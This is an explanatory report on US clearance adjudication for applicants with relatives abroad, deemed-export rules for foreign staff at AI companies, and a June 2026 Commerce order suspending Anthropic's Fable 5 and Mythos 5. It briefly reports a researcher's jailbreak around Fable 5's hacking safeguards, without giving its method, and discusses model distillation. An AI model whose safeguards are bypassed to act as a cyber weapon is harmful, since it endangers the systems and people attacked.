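Guideline B also covers relatives in friendly countries, which can want American technology too. *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work*, published by the law firm Tully Legal, warns against simply sorting countries into friendly and hostile ones, although it accepts that the risk of coercion is much higher under an authoritarian government.

Clearance decisions can depend heavily on the details, as two decisions by the same judge show. In *ISCR Case No. 12-00084*, Goldstein (2014) denied a clearance to a man who had visited his wife's family in Taiwan every year since 2005 and whose brother-in-law worked for a Taiwanese government agency. In *ISCR Case No. 15-00938*, Goldstein (2017) found the concerns mitigated for a dual citizen of Taiwan with a brother, sisters and parents-in-law there, even though he was eligible for a Taiwanese pension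 of $60 a month. The brother-in-law's government job, which Goldstein singled out in her summary of the 2014 case, may explain the difference.

Other cases about friendly countries have ended in both approvals and denials. Matchinski (2013), in *ISCR Case No. 12-06276*, cleared a woman with an Israeli husband and in-laws because she could be expected to act in American interests. Benson (2024), in *ISCR Case No. 23-01677*, also cleared a man with a sibling and an uncle in Taiwan and a financial interest abroad.

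In December 2025, a judge ruled in favor of an applicant with parents in Taiwan (Cefola, 2025, *ISCR Case No. 22-02603*), but the Appeal Board reversed the decision in February 2026. According to the passage Harvey quotes, the Board relied on the applicant's regular communication with his parents and his visits to them.

### What the Appeal Board presumes

The Board's presumption that people feel affection or obligation towards their immediate family, and towards their spouse's, goes back at least to ISCR Case No. 01-03120 in 2002. The Board restated the extension to in-laws in 2009, in ISCR Case No. 07-17673. Other rulings that Harvey cites leave applicants little room to rebut it:

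- **A single relative can be enough.** In ISCR Case No. 08-02864 (2009), which discussed a father's visits to Iran, the Board held that a close relationship with even one person abroad can create the potential for foreign influence.
- **Contact need not be weekly to count as frequent.** Contact every two or three months qualified in ISCR Case No. 14-05986 (2016). In ISCR Case No. 04-09541 (2006), the Board found that contact with siblings in Iran every four or five months was not casual and infrequent.
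- **Obscure relatives are still a concern.** The Board held in the 2026 Taiwan case that relatives' obscurity is no meaningful measure of risk, because the concern comes from the relationship itself.

The foreign government's character then affects how much the applicant must prove. Under ISCR Case No. 05-03250 (2007), judges must consider its intelligence history and human rights record. Under ISCR Case No. 07-14508 (2008), they must also assess current conditions in the country accurately. In the Hong Kong case, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals applied these rulings and treated relatives in Hong Kong as relatives under Chinese rule, citing the security laws that took effect there in 2020 and 2024. It also noted that federal statutes name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in connection with foreign malign influence, and it treats all four as hostile.

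A 2002 decision, ISCR Case No. 01-26893, required applicants with relatives in hostile countries to make a "very strong showing" that the ties posed no security risk. Recent decisions refer instead to a "very heavy burden", which probably means much the same in practice. The government needs only "substantial evidence" to establish a concern, which is less than a preponderance. Once it does, a strong presumption against granting the clearance applies under *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a 1990 Ninth Circuit decision.

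The significance of money held abroad depends on how much the person has in the United States. A 2003 decision that the Board cited in the Hong Kong case explains that $5,000 abroad means less for someone with $200,000 in the United States than for someone with $20,000.

### Why similar families get different results

Part of the answer is timing. In *ISCR Case No. 04-06564*, Henry (2005) cleared a man whose Chinese-born wife had regular contact with her father and sister in China, though he had no real contact with them. Two decades later, on fairly similar facts, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reversed the grant of a clearance to the man who shared no language with his Chinese in-laws. His wife spoke every week to a cousin who had grown up with her like a sister.

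The Board had already set its demanding standard for hostile countries by 2002, so a change in that standard does not explain the difference. American officials have become much more worried about China since then, and judges must base their decisions on current conditions. The 2005 decision also applied an older version of the guidelines. An old grant is therefore a limited guide for an engineer today, even if the family circumstances match her own.

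Length of residence is a weaker explanation. In *ISCR Case No. 16-03625*, Lynch (2018) denied access to a man who had lived in the United States since 1985 and been a citizen since 1998. His father and two sisters lived in China, and he was in frequent contact with them and visited almost every year. A year later, Leonard decided for the woman who had become a citizen in 2000. Six months after that, in *ISCR Case No. 18-02523*, Noel (2019) denied a clearance to another naturalised woman because of her relationships with Chinese citizens.

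Having a lawyer does not seem to explain the pattern either. The applicants before Lynch and Noel had lawyers and lost, while those before Leonard, Borgstrom and Benson represented themselves and won. These are only a handful of cases, and people with harder cases may be more likely to hire a lawyer.

Much therefore depends on the individual judge, especially on how they assess the strength of American ties, which the guidelines do not quantify. The Appeal Board mainly limits judges' discretion to grant clearances. It reversed grants in the Hong Kong case, the 2026 Taiwan case and the case of the Chinese in-laws, and let the denial in the Russian case stand. It applies the same formal standard of review to both sides, but applicants with family in a hostile country start with such a heavy burden that a denial is easier to justify than a grant. The Board could have sent the Hong Kong case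 back to the judge, but it reversed because it considered denial the clear outcome, so better reasoning from the judge might not have saved the applicant.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that a foreign intelligence service chooses whom to threaten, and it may care little whether the target is honest or whether her mother is politically active. In ISCR Case No. 17-04208, a 2019 case about relatives in Hong Kong, the Board wrote that even a person of the highest character could be tempted to put relatives' well-being first.

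However, the approach is hard to reconcile with an individual assessment. An engineer with parents in China gains little by showing that her parents are obscure or that she is loyal. Her life in the United States may count for more, but that was not enough for the mechanical engineer or the man who had lived there since 1985. For these applicants, the inquiry comes close to a rule about where their parents live. Clearance law then resembles the deemed-export rule in giving great weight to a country, but it does so for American citizens. Whether such relatives make espionage more likely is a separate, empirical question.

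### How often Guideline B leads to denial

Guideline B seems to have no published denial rate. ClearanceJobs describes foreign influence and foreign contacts as two of the top causes of clearance denial and revocation, but gives no percentage. Judges have continued to grant some clearances under the guideline, as Garcia did in *ISCR Case No. 22-01017* (2023) and Hogan did in *ISCR Case No. 23-02606* (2026).

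Counting DOHA's published decisions would overstate the denial rate for applicants as a whole, because the decisions cover contested cases and leave out approvals made from the file. They also leave out people who withdraw and people whose employers expect a refusal and so never sponsor them. Estimating the denial rate for engineers with parents in China would require the government to publish the number of such applicants and the outcome at each stage.

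## The deemed-export rule inside an AI company

The deemed-export rule could have applied to the mechanical engineer who lost his clearance case in July 2026 because of his parents in China, but only during his early years in the United States, when he was on a visa. An AI company can usually check an employee's immigration status and country more easily than it can predict what the employee will see, hear or copy at work. BIS wrote the main definitions in 2016, and frontier developers now have things like model weights and systems that write technical instructions on request, which don't fit those definitions neatly.

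### What counts as a release

Under BIS's *Part 734*, inspecting an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. Letting a foreign visitor walk past racks of servers is therefore not a release of chip design technology, because the visitor learns nothing about how to design the chips inside.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to an item is not a release, and that seeing it briefly is not necessarily one. An engineer whose account lets her open a controlled repository has therefore not received its contents until she opens it. Her employer would still be unwise to leave the permission in place, because it might later have to prove that she never used it.

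Under a separate provision, giving someone a password or decryption key requires the same authorisation as giving them the technology it protects, if the giver knows that a release will result. Being able to access encrypted technology does not count as a release if the encryption meets the standard in the regulations and nobody has deliberately stored the data in a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese systems administrator in California could therefore maintain the disks that hold a company's encrypted files, as long as nobody gave her the means to decrypt them.

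For deemed-export licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Two Chinese citizens working on visas at the same company can therefore be treated differently. An engineer who came directly from Beijing counts as Chinese, while one who first became a permanent resident of Canada and has kept that status counts as Canadian, even if her parents live in Beijing.

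Developers with foreign offices face a parallel rule. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Chinese employee in London, it makes a "deemed reexport" to China, unless an exception in section 734.20 applies.

### Object code, publication and research

The exclusion for object code covers only deemed exports, so a foreign employee who carries a compiled program abroad still exports it.

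BIS counts unclassified technology or software as published, and so outside the EAR, if someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. A developer that posts its model weights for anyone to download and pass on has published them. Work submitted to a journal or an open conference, including algorithms and datasets, also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance, so researchers can send a manuscript to a foreign reviewer before it appears. Encryption software can remain subject to the EAR even after publication.

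The exclusion for fundamental research covers results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish, so it helps universities much more than frontier developers. If a Chinese doctoral student finds a cheaper way to train large models, and she and her supervisor plan to publish the method, they can discuss it without raising any export question. If a company makes the same discovery, the method becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to keep it secret, although sharing it with the student would not necessarily require a licence.

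The exclusion allows some restrictions on publication. A company that sponsors university research may check that a paper does not disclose the company's own secrets, and may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. However, the exclusion covers only the results of the research. If a chip maker gives a university laboratory a controlled design, the design remains controlled even though the laboratory will publish its findings.

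### Chip technology and training code

An AI company holds four kinds of material that might raise a deemed-export question. Their legal positions have differed considerably since a BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

| Material | Position since 19 November 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip technology | On the Commerce Control List | Whether a particular licence requirement extends to staff in the United States |
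| Training source code | Within the deemed-export rule, but probably needs no licence in most cases | Whether a repository contains something on the list |
| Model weights | No list entry of their own | Whether weights are "technology" at all |
| Model outputs | No general control on outputs | Whether a generated answer can itself be controlled technology |

Chip technology is the most tightly controlled. An AI company may hold such technology because it designs its own processors or because a supplier has shared confidential details of a future one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule, explains that advanced computing items and related technology need licences for several groups of countries, including China, and that BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

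A Chinese chip designer in California may not need a licence, because BIS sometimes exempts deemed exports from a requirement that covers shipments of the same item, as its 2025 control on model weights did for many employees. A company therefore has to read the licence requirement for the particular technology before concluding that its staff need licences. Much of that requirement is in section 742.6 of the regulations. Engineers who only run training jobs on a chip are in a different position, because they normally learn nothing about how to design or make it.

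Whether training code needs a licence depends on whether it is on the Commerce Control List. The 2025 rule added weights to the list but not the code that produces them. The November 2026 rule is mainly about chips, the companies that design and make them, and data centres. Most training code is therefore probably EAR99, which would let a company show it to a Chinese engineer without a licence. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a law firm's alert to employers, is more cautious. It warns that access to "certain AI model training parameters" may require authorisation, but does not name a list entry that covers them.

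Besides training code, a large repository may include software written for unreleased chips, or encryption software, which has its own entry. Section 734.17 defines the export of encryption software as sending it out of the country or transferring it to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. That definition seems to leave out a foreign colleague who reads the software at her desk. It does not apply to technical know-how about encryption.

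### Model weights and the end of entry 4E091

The Harvard Law Review essay says that access to weights is probably a release of technology, since weights and the model's architecture together are the whole working model. But there is a reasonable argument that weights are more like object code than a design drawing, because a person who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers that only a machine can use. If weights were legally object code, a company could copy them to a Chinese employee's laptop in California without making a deemed export, although sending them to Beijing would still be an export.

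BIS adopted the first view in January 2025, when it created entry 4E091 in the list's technology section. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's account of the AI Diffusion Rule, describes the entry as the first export control on AI models. It covered the unpublished weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, counting both the initial run and later training.

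The threshold could also rise. The entry excluded any closed model that had taken fewer operations to train than the most advanced open model. If someone had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have dropped out. When a company built on an open model, the entry covered the result only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) noted that no known open model exceeded 10^26 operations at the time, so the floating threshold had no immediate effect.

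Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any destination. BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside a group of 18 partners that included Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from partner countries could use a licence exception if they met specified security conditions for storing the weights, including standards for personnel. The control also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR.

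The rule was much less strict for employees. According to King & Spalding, the licence requirement did not apply when companies headquartered in partner countries disclosed technology or source code to foreign nationals who were their "permanent regular employees". ArentFox Schiff includes the United States among those countries. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could therefore have worked directly with weights that her employer could not have sent to a Brazilian company without a licence. An intern or visiting academic might not have qualified. Although BIS considered the weights sensitive enough to control worldwide, it did not require individual licences for a developer's permanent staff, probably because of the disruption this would have caused.

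Companies never had to comply with the control, because Commerce decided in May 2025, before the compliance date, not to enforce it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that a replacement would follow at an unspecified date. The announcement left some doubt about whether the existing rule had already been rescinded. GAO found that the department's web page described the rescission as "announced", while the PDF of the same press release described it as "initiated". The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded at that point, but GAO's account is more reliable, because Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process.

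The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). That rule was meant to rescind only portions of the 2025 framework. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a new interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed entry 4E091 and the companion control on weights produced abroad.

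Entry 4E091 is therefore no longer in force, so model weights have no entry of their own, although BIS may still regard them as technology. Unless another control applies, a company can ordinarily give its weights to a Chinese engineer in the United States without a licence. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on one company through an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

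The new rule covers a different kind of access, the remote use of computing power. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant shift, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR. The test depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese engineer's citizenship does not trigger it when she works for an American developer. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

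### Outputs that contain controlled information

Removing the entry for weights did not settle whether a model's outputs are controlled. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on foreign staff at AI companies, argues that outputs can be controlled technology in some cases. It gives the example of tests that developers run before release to see whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with cyberattacks. If a foreign employee runs such a test and the model supplies information necessary to produce a listed item, the answer seems to meet the definition of technology, even though a model wrote it.

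The Harvard Law Review essay attributes a similar theory to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. It objects that future answers do not exist yet, so a person who could obtain them has only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. This is a good objection to controlling a whole model because of what it might produce, but it is much weaker once the engineer has a particular answer on her screen. The June 2026 order made public a separate dispute over whether using a model remotely releases the model itself.

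The exclusion for published information is also hard to apply to a model's answers. If the model repeats a textbook, the answer is not subject to the EAR. But a capable model might combine facts from many public documents into a working procedure that nobody has published, and *Part 734* contains no test for when a new combination of public facts becomes new technology. A human consultant can raise the same problem, but she usually knows which secrets she has been told and writes far less than a model does. A developer would need specialists to judge individual answers, often after the foreign employee had already read them.

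Some answers might also contain military technical data, which would bring in the stricter ITAR rules. A developer cannot reliably predict what an answer will contain, so deciding in advance who may run the most dangerous tests is probably safer.

### Applying for a licence for a Chinese engineer

Suppose an AI company wants an engineer to help design its next processor. She is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa, and the company has concluded that it needs a licence to show her the design. Some licence exceptions allow releases to citizens of partner countries, but Just Security reports that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

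The company will have faced this question before she started work. Upadhyay explains that an employer filing an H-1B petition must certify on Form I-129 that it either does not need a licence to release controlled technology to the worker or will get one first. The company has to classify its technology before it can sign honestly. If it planned to put her on ordinary software and later moves her to the chip team, it should check again, because its original certification was based on different work.

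The company, not the engineer, then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The application gives her name, address and country of citizenship. BIS says the personal information it requests normally comes from a CV or the company's background checks. It justifies the review by saying that working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor is the most effective way to pass on design know-how. Just Security describes one application for each foreign person, so a team with five Chinese engineers would need five, although older BIS instructions seem to allow several names on one form.

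Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, lets the departments of Defense, State and Energy review applications to BIS. Disagreements go to interagency committees. The order sets a 90-day limit for deciding an application or referring it to the president, but some delays do not count toward it, such as time the applicant spends gathering more information.

Just Security reports that BIS assesses the engineer's CV for the risk of diversion, in which the technology reaches someone the licence does not cover. BIS can require the company to follow particular safeguards as a condition of approval. Until BIS decides, the company must keep her away from the controlled design. She can do other work in the meantime, but if the decision takes several months, she could lose most of her role in a chip project.

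Her likely wait is hard to estimate. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS processed licence applications more slowly on average over that period, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown, but gives no number of days. That finding covers all licences, including those for physical goods.

BIS does not seem to publish current figures on how many companies apply for deemed-export licences, for which nationalities, how often it approves applications and how long it takes to decide. Clearance applicants at least have regular figures on processing times. A developer deciding whether to hire a Chinese chip designer has to rely on its lawyers' experience, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS refuses many such applications or approves most of them with conditions.

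The penalties give companies a reason to apply for a licence when they are unsure. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine under the EAR at roughly $374,000 per violation or a higher alternative amount, and wilful violations can lead to prison terms of up to 20 years. In the large EAR cases she cites, Seagate paid $300 million over shipments to a restricted foreign company, and Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design tools. These cases show that BIS pursues technology companies, but they did not involve an engineer reading files at work, so they are little evidence of how often it pursues deemed exports.

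### The technology control plan

Some applications need a supporting technology control plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in the plan: management commitment to compliance, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and awareness, and self-evaluation. Its guidance does not specify how strict each element must be.

The plan might give the chip engineer a badge that opens her own laboratory but not the one next door, and limit her account to the files the licence covers. Her colleagues would need training too, because one of them could make an unlicensed release by explaining a drawing the licence doesn't cover, even in casual conversation. Self-evaluation would include checking periodically that her permissions still match the licence.

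An AI company also has to plan for information that did not exist when it set the permissions. In most industries, a log of opened files shows what an employee received. Just Security notes that a file log would miss controlled information that an internal model generates on demand, and recommends that developers log prompts and outputs instead. Prompt and output logs would let a company investigate a suspected release and decide whether to report it to the government. They would not prevent the first release, because the engineer sees the answer as soon as the model produces it. They would also be sensitive, since they would gather any dangerous answers in one place.

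A plan is mainly useful for limiting the licence requirement to a few jobs. If only the chip team can open the processor design, the company does not need to consider licences for every foreign engineer who works on the model's user interface. A plan does not replace a licence where the rules require one.

### How much the engineer's background counts

The deemed-export rule comes closest to a clearance inquiry during the CV review, when officials look beyond the employee's citizenship and consider whether she in particular might pass the technology on. Her CV would show where she studied and worked, but it would not normally show that her parents live in Shanghai, how often she calls them or whether she expects to inherit their flat.

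Under the Bureau's guidance, family ties are relevant only when a person's status is uncertain, for example because information suggests involvement with prohibited organisations or with missile or nuclear work. The guidance does not require reviewers to study the relatives of an engineer who is plainly a Chinese citizen with no other residency. Reviewers may still learn about those relatives from other government records, and the published guidance does not cover how they would weigh that information.

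A foreign employee's ties to another employer can matter more than her family ties. The guidance describes an Indian citizen who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. An American company that hires him needs a licence only for technology that requires one for export to India. A second Indian citizen is on sabbatical from a listed organisation and remains on its staff. The Bureau treats a release to him as a release to that organisation, so the American company needs a licence even for proprietary technology that it could otherwise send to India without one.

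By the same reasoning, an AI company that hosts a visiting researcher from a listed Chinese university might need a licence to show her ordinary training code. It would not need one to show the same code to a Chinese engineer who had resigned from that university. The distinction is easy to apply, but it is a crude measure of influence, because someone who resigned last month may still be close to her former supervisor.

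A clearance adjudicator would want to know about that friendship, but a contractor's employee could contest the concern before a judge. The engineer gets no comparable hearing on her loyalties in the export review. That review is also much narrower, because BIS decides only whether a company may release particular technology to her. If it refuses, she is still free to keep her job and work on anything that doesn't need a licence.

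A green card would make any such review unnecessary, even if BIS had refused a licence the year before because of her career in China.

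## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

For two weeks in June 2026, immigrants working at Anthropic needed either a green card or a government licence to lawfully use its two newest models. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement on Anthropic alone, by letter, without relying on any entry in the Commerce Control List. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the order as the first time Washington had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

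### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. The company had kept Mythos from wide release because of its hacking ability. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

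Officials then learned from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that found a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

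The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he expressly included deemed exports. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. As an is-informed letter, it took effect immediately, without public comment.

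Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The administration may have wanted this result. The jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and according to Sacks, officials had first asked for a fix or a withdrawal, not a nationality check. Foreign status seems to have mattered mainly because export law let Commerce restrict foreigners' access within hours.

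### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, a day after more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

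The second letter did not change the licence requirement for Fable 5. Read literally, it let a visa holder at Anthropic work with Mythos while the company still needed a licence to show her Fable, the version with more safeguards. Commerce was probably thinking about Fable's release to the public and may have overlooked the letter's effect on jobs inside the company.

Under the exemption for partner organisations, a foreigner's access depended on her employer. A Canadian engineer at an approved company could use Mythos, but an equally trustworthy Canadian at a start-up outside the annex could not. Lutnick based the exemption on his finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and the published extracts mention no check on individual employees. He also reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

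The third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick sent it to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments that Reuters saw in the letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None concerned its employees' nationality. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

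Anthropic, as the exporter, had to obtain any licence, but whether it needed one depended on who was using the model.

| User | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen or green-card holder in the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic employee on a visa | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Foreign employee of an approved organisation | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
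| Any other foreign person | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence |

### Whom the order reached

Anthropic and many news reports wrote about "foreign nationals", a phrase that ordinarily includes green-card holders. Lutnick's letter used "foreign person", and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the regulatory definition of that term applied. That definition excludes US citizens and permanent residents, so an engineer from Shanghai who had become either could use the models in San Francisco without a licence or any inquiry into her family. A British colleague on a work visa needed a licence even if he had never been to China.

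The deemed-export rule normally depends on the technology and the person's country, but the June letter applied regardless of either. The letter was also stricter towards Anthropic's staff than the unenforced 2025 control on model weights, which would have exempted a developer's permanent employees. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to systems it was evaluating.

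Americans abroad were not exempt, because the letter covered every destination as well as every foreign person. If using a hosted model counts as exporting it, as Commerce assumed, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let an American employee log in from a hotel in Toronto.

It is unclear how many of Anthropic's staff the order covered. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that many were foreign nationals, but the company has not published a figure. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign persons must have been smaller. Even so, Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might bar some of the researchers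 Anthropic needed to fix the security problem.

The order poorly matched the danger Commerce had identified. Lutnick's letter referred to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but the order treated a Canadian and a Russian alike and did not cover an American whose parents lived in Moscow. A clearance adjudicator would probably have worried most about the American. But judging people individually takes months, and Commerce wanted a rule that would apply that evening. A company can quickly check immigration status in its personnel files, although Anthropic had no such files for its customers.

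Foreign employees also had less opportunity to respond than clearance applicants, who can contest a denial at a hearing. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and its engineers on visas lost access to the models under a general rule, without any allegation against them individually.

### The statute and the country list

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence for an item if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

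The letter went far beyond those countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply a requirement on these grounds to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could answer that diversion often runs through third countries. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore, for example, and his prompts might not reveal who he was. This is a reasonable argument for restricting customers whom Anthropic could not identify, but a much weaker one for restricting a British employee in its own office, whose identity and work the company already knew.

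Commerce also had to show that the EAR's controls covered the models. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology also requires an item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published software because Fable was so widely available. This defence seems weak, because Anthropic had given the public access to the model's answers but kept the model itself secret, and customers could not pass on copies.

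Other legal powers would have caused different problems. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions, covers a broader range of dealings with foreigners than export law, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under entry 0Y521, a holding category, once it has settled which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer would then learn the threshold at the same time.

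### Whether using a model releases it

Commerce had a stronger case where employees could open the weights themselves, a situation Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export controls. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses Fable over the internet. A control on weights alone would therefore have covered Anthropic's employees on visas but missed almost everyone who could have exploited the jailbreak.

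To apply the order to ordinary users, Commerce had to treat a prompt and its answer as an export of the model. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reported on 30 June 2026 that the opinions were still on the BIS website and that companies had widely relied on them. An agency can change its position, but Mayer Brown reads the June letter as simply assuming the power to treat remote use as an export.

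A bill in Congress also suggests that the power was in doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items it controls. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the letters on 30 June. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The bill alone is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. But together with the three opinions, it makes it hard to argue that the power was already clear.

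The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips still depends on the export of a physical item, so it left open how export rules apply to remote use of models. When a foreign engineer sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, no such item is exported.

### Commerce's best case

Commerce's strongest argument for treating use as a release rests on distillation, in which people send a model many questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers allow a rival to reproduce much of what a model can do, Commerce can argue that Anthropic is gradually releasing its technology without sharing the weights.

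The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing a model's answers to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn every answer into a release. The comparison isn't perfect, because BIS wrote the object-code exclusion into its regulations and has no similar provision for distillation. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop one employee from asking a question.

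Commerce could also argue that some outputs, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would then have to justify a complete ban on foreign access as a precaution, based on the weakness of Anthropic's safeguards. The legal argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Commerce had reason to be concerned about foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown doubts much of Commerce's legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk. But Commerce also needed to establish that every use of the models was an export, which does not follow from their being dangerous.

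Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said he based the decision on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that an is-informed letter does not need approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement alone, but an application from Anthropic to show the models to its own engineers could have gone to all three departments for review.

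Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic had made a similar complaint on 12 June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Some people suspected a political motive for the order, because the Pentagon had tried to exclude Anthropic from government work earlier in the year after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. On 27 August, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this attempt was unlawful retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge noted that the Pentagon had previously given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months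 of vetting. The ruling concerned actions in February and March under different legal powers, so it does not establish that the June order was also retaliation. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, so the suspicion would be hard to keep out of a court case about it.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

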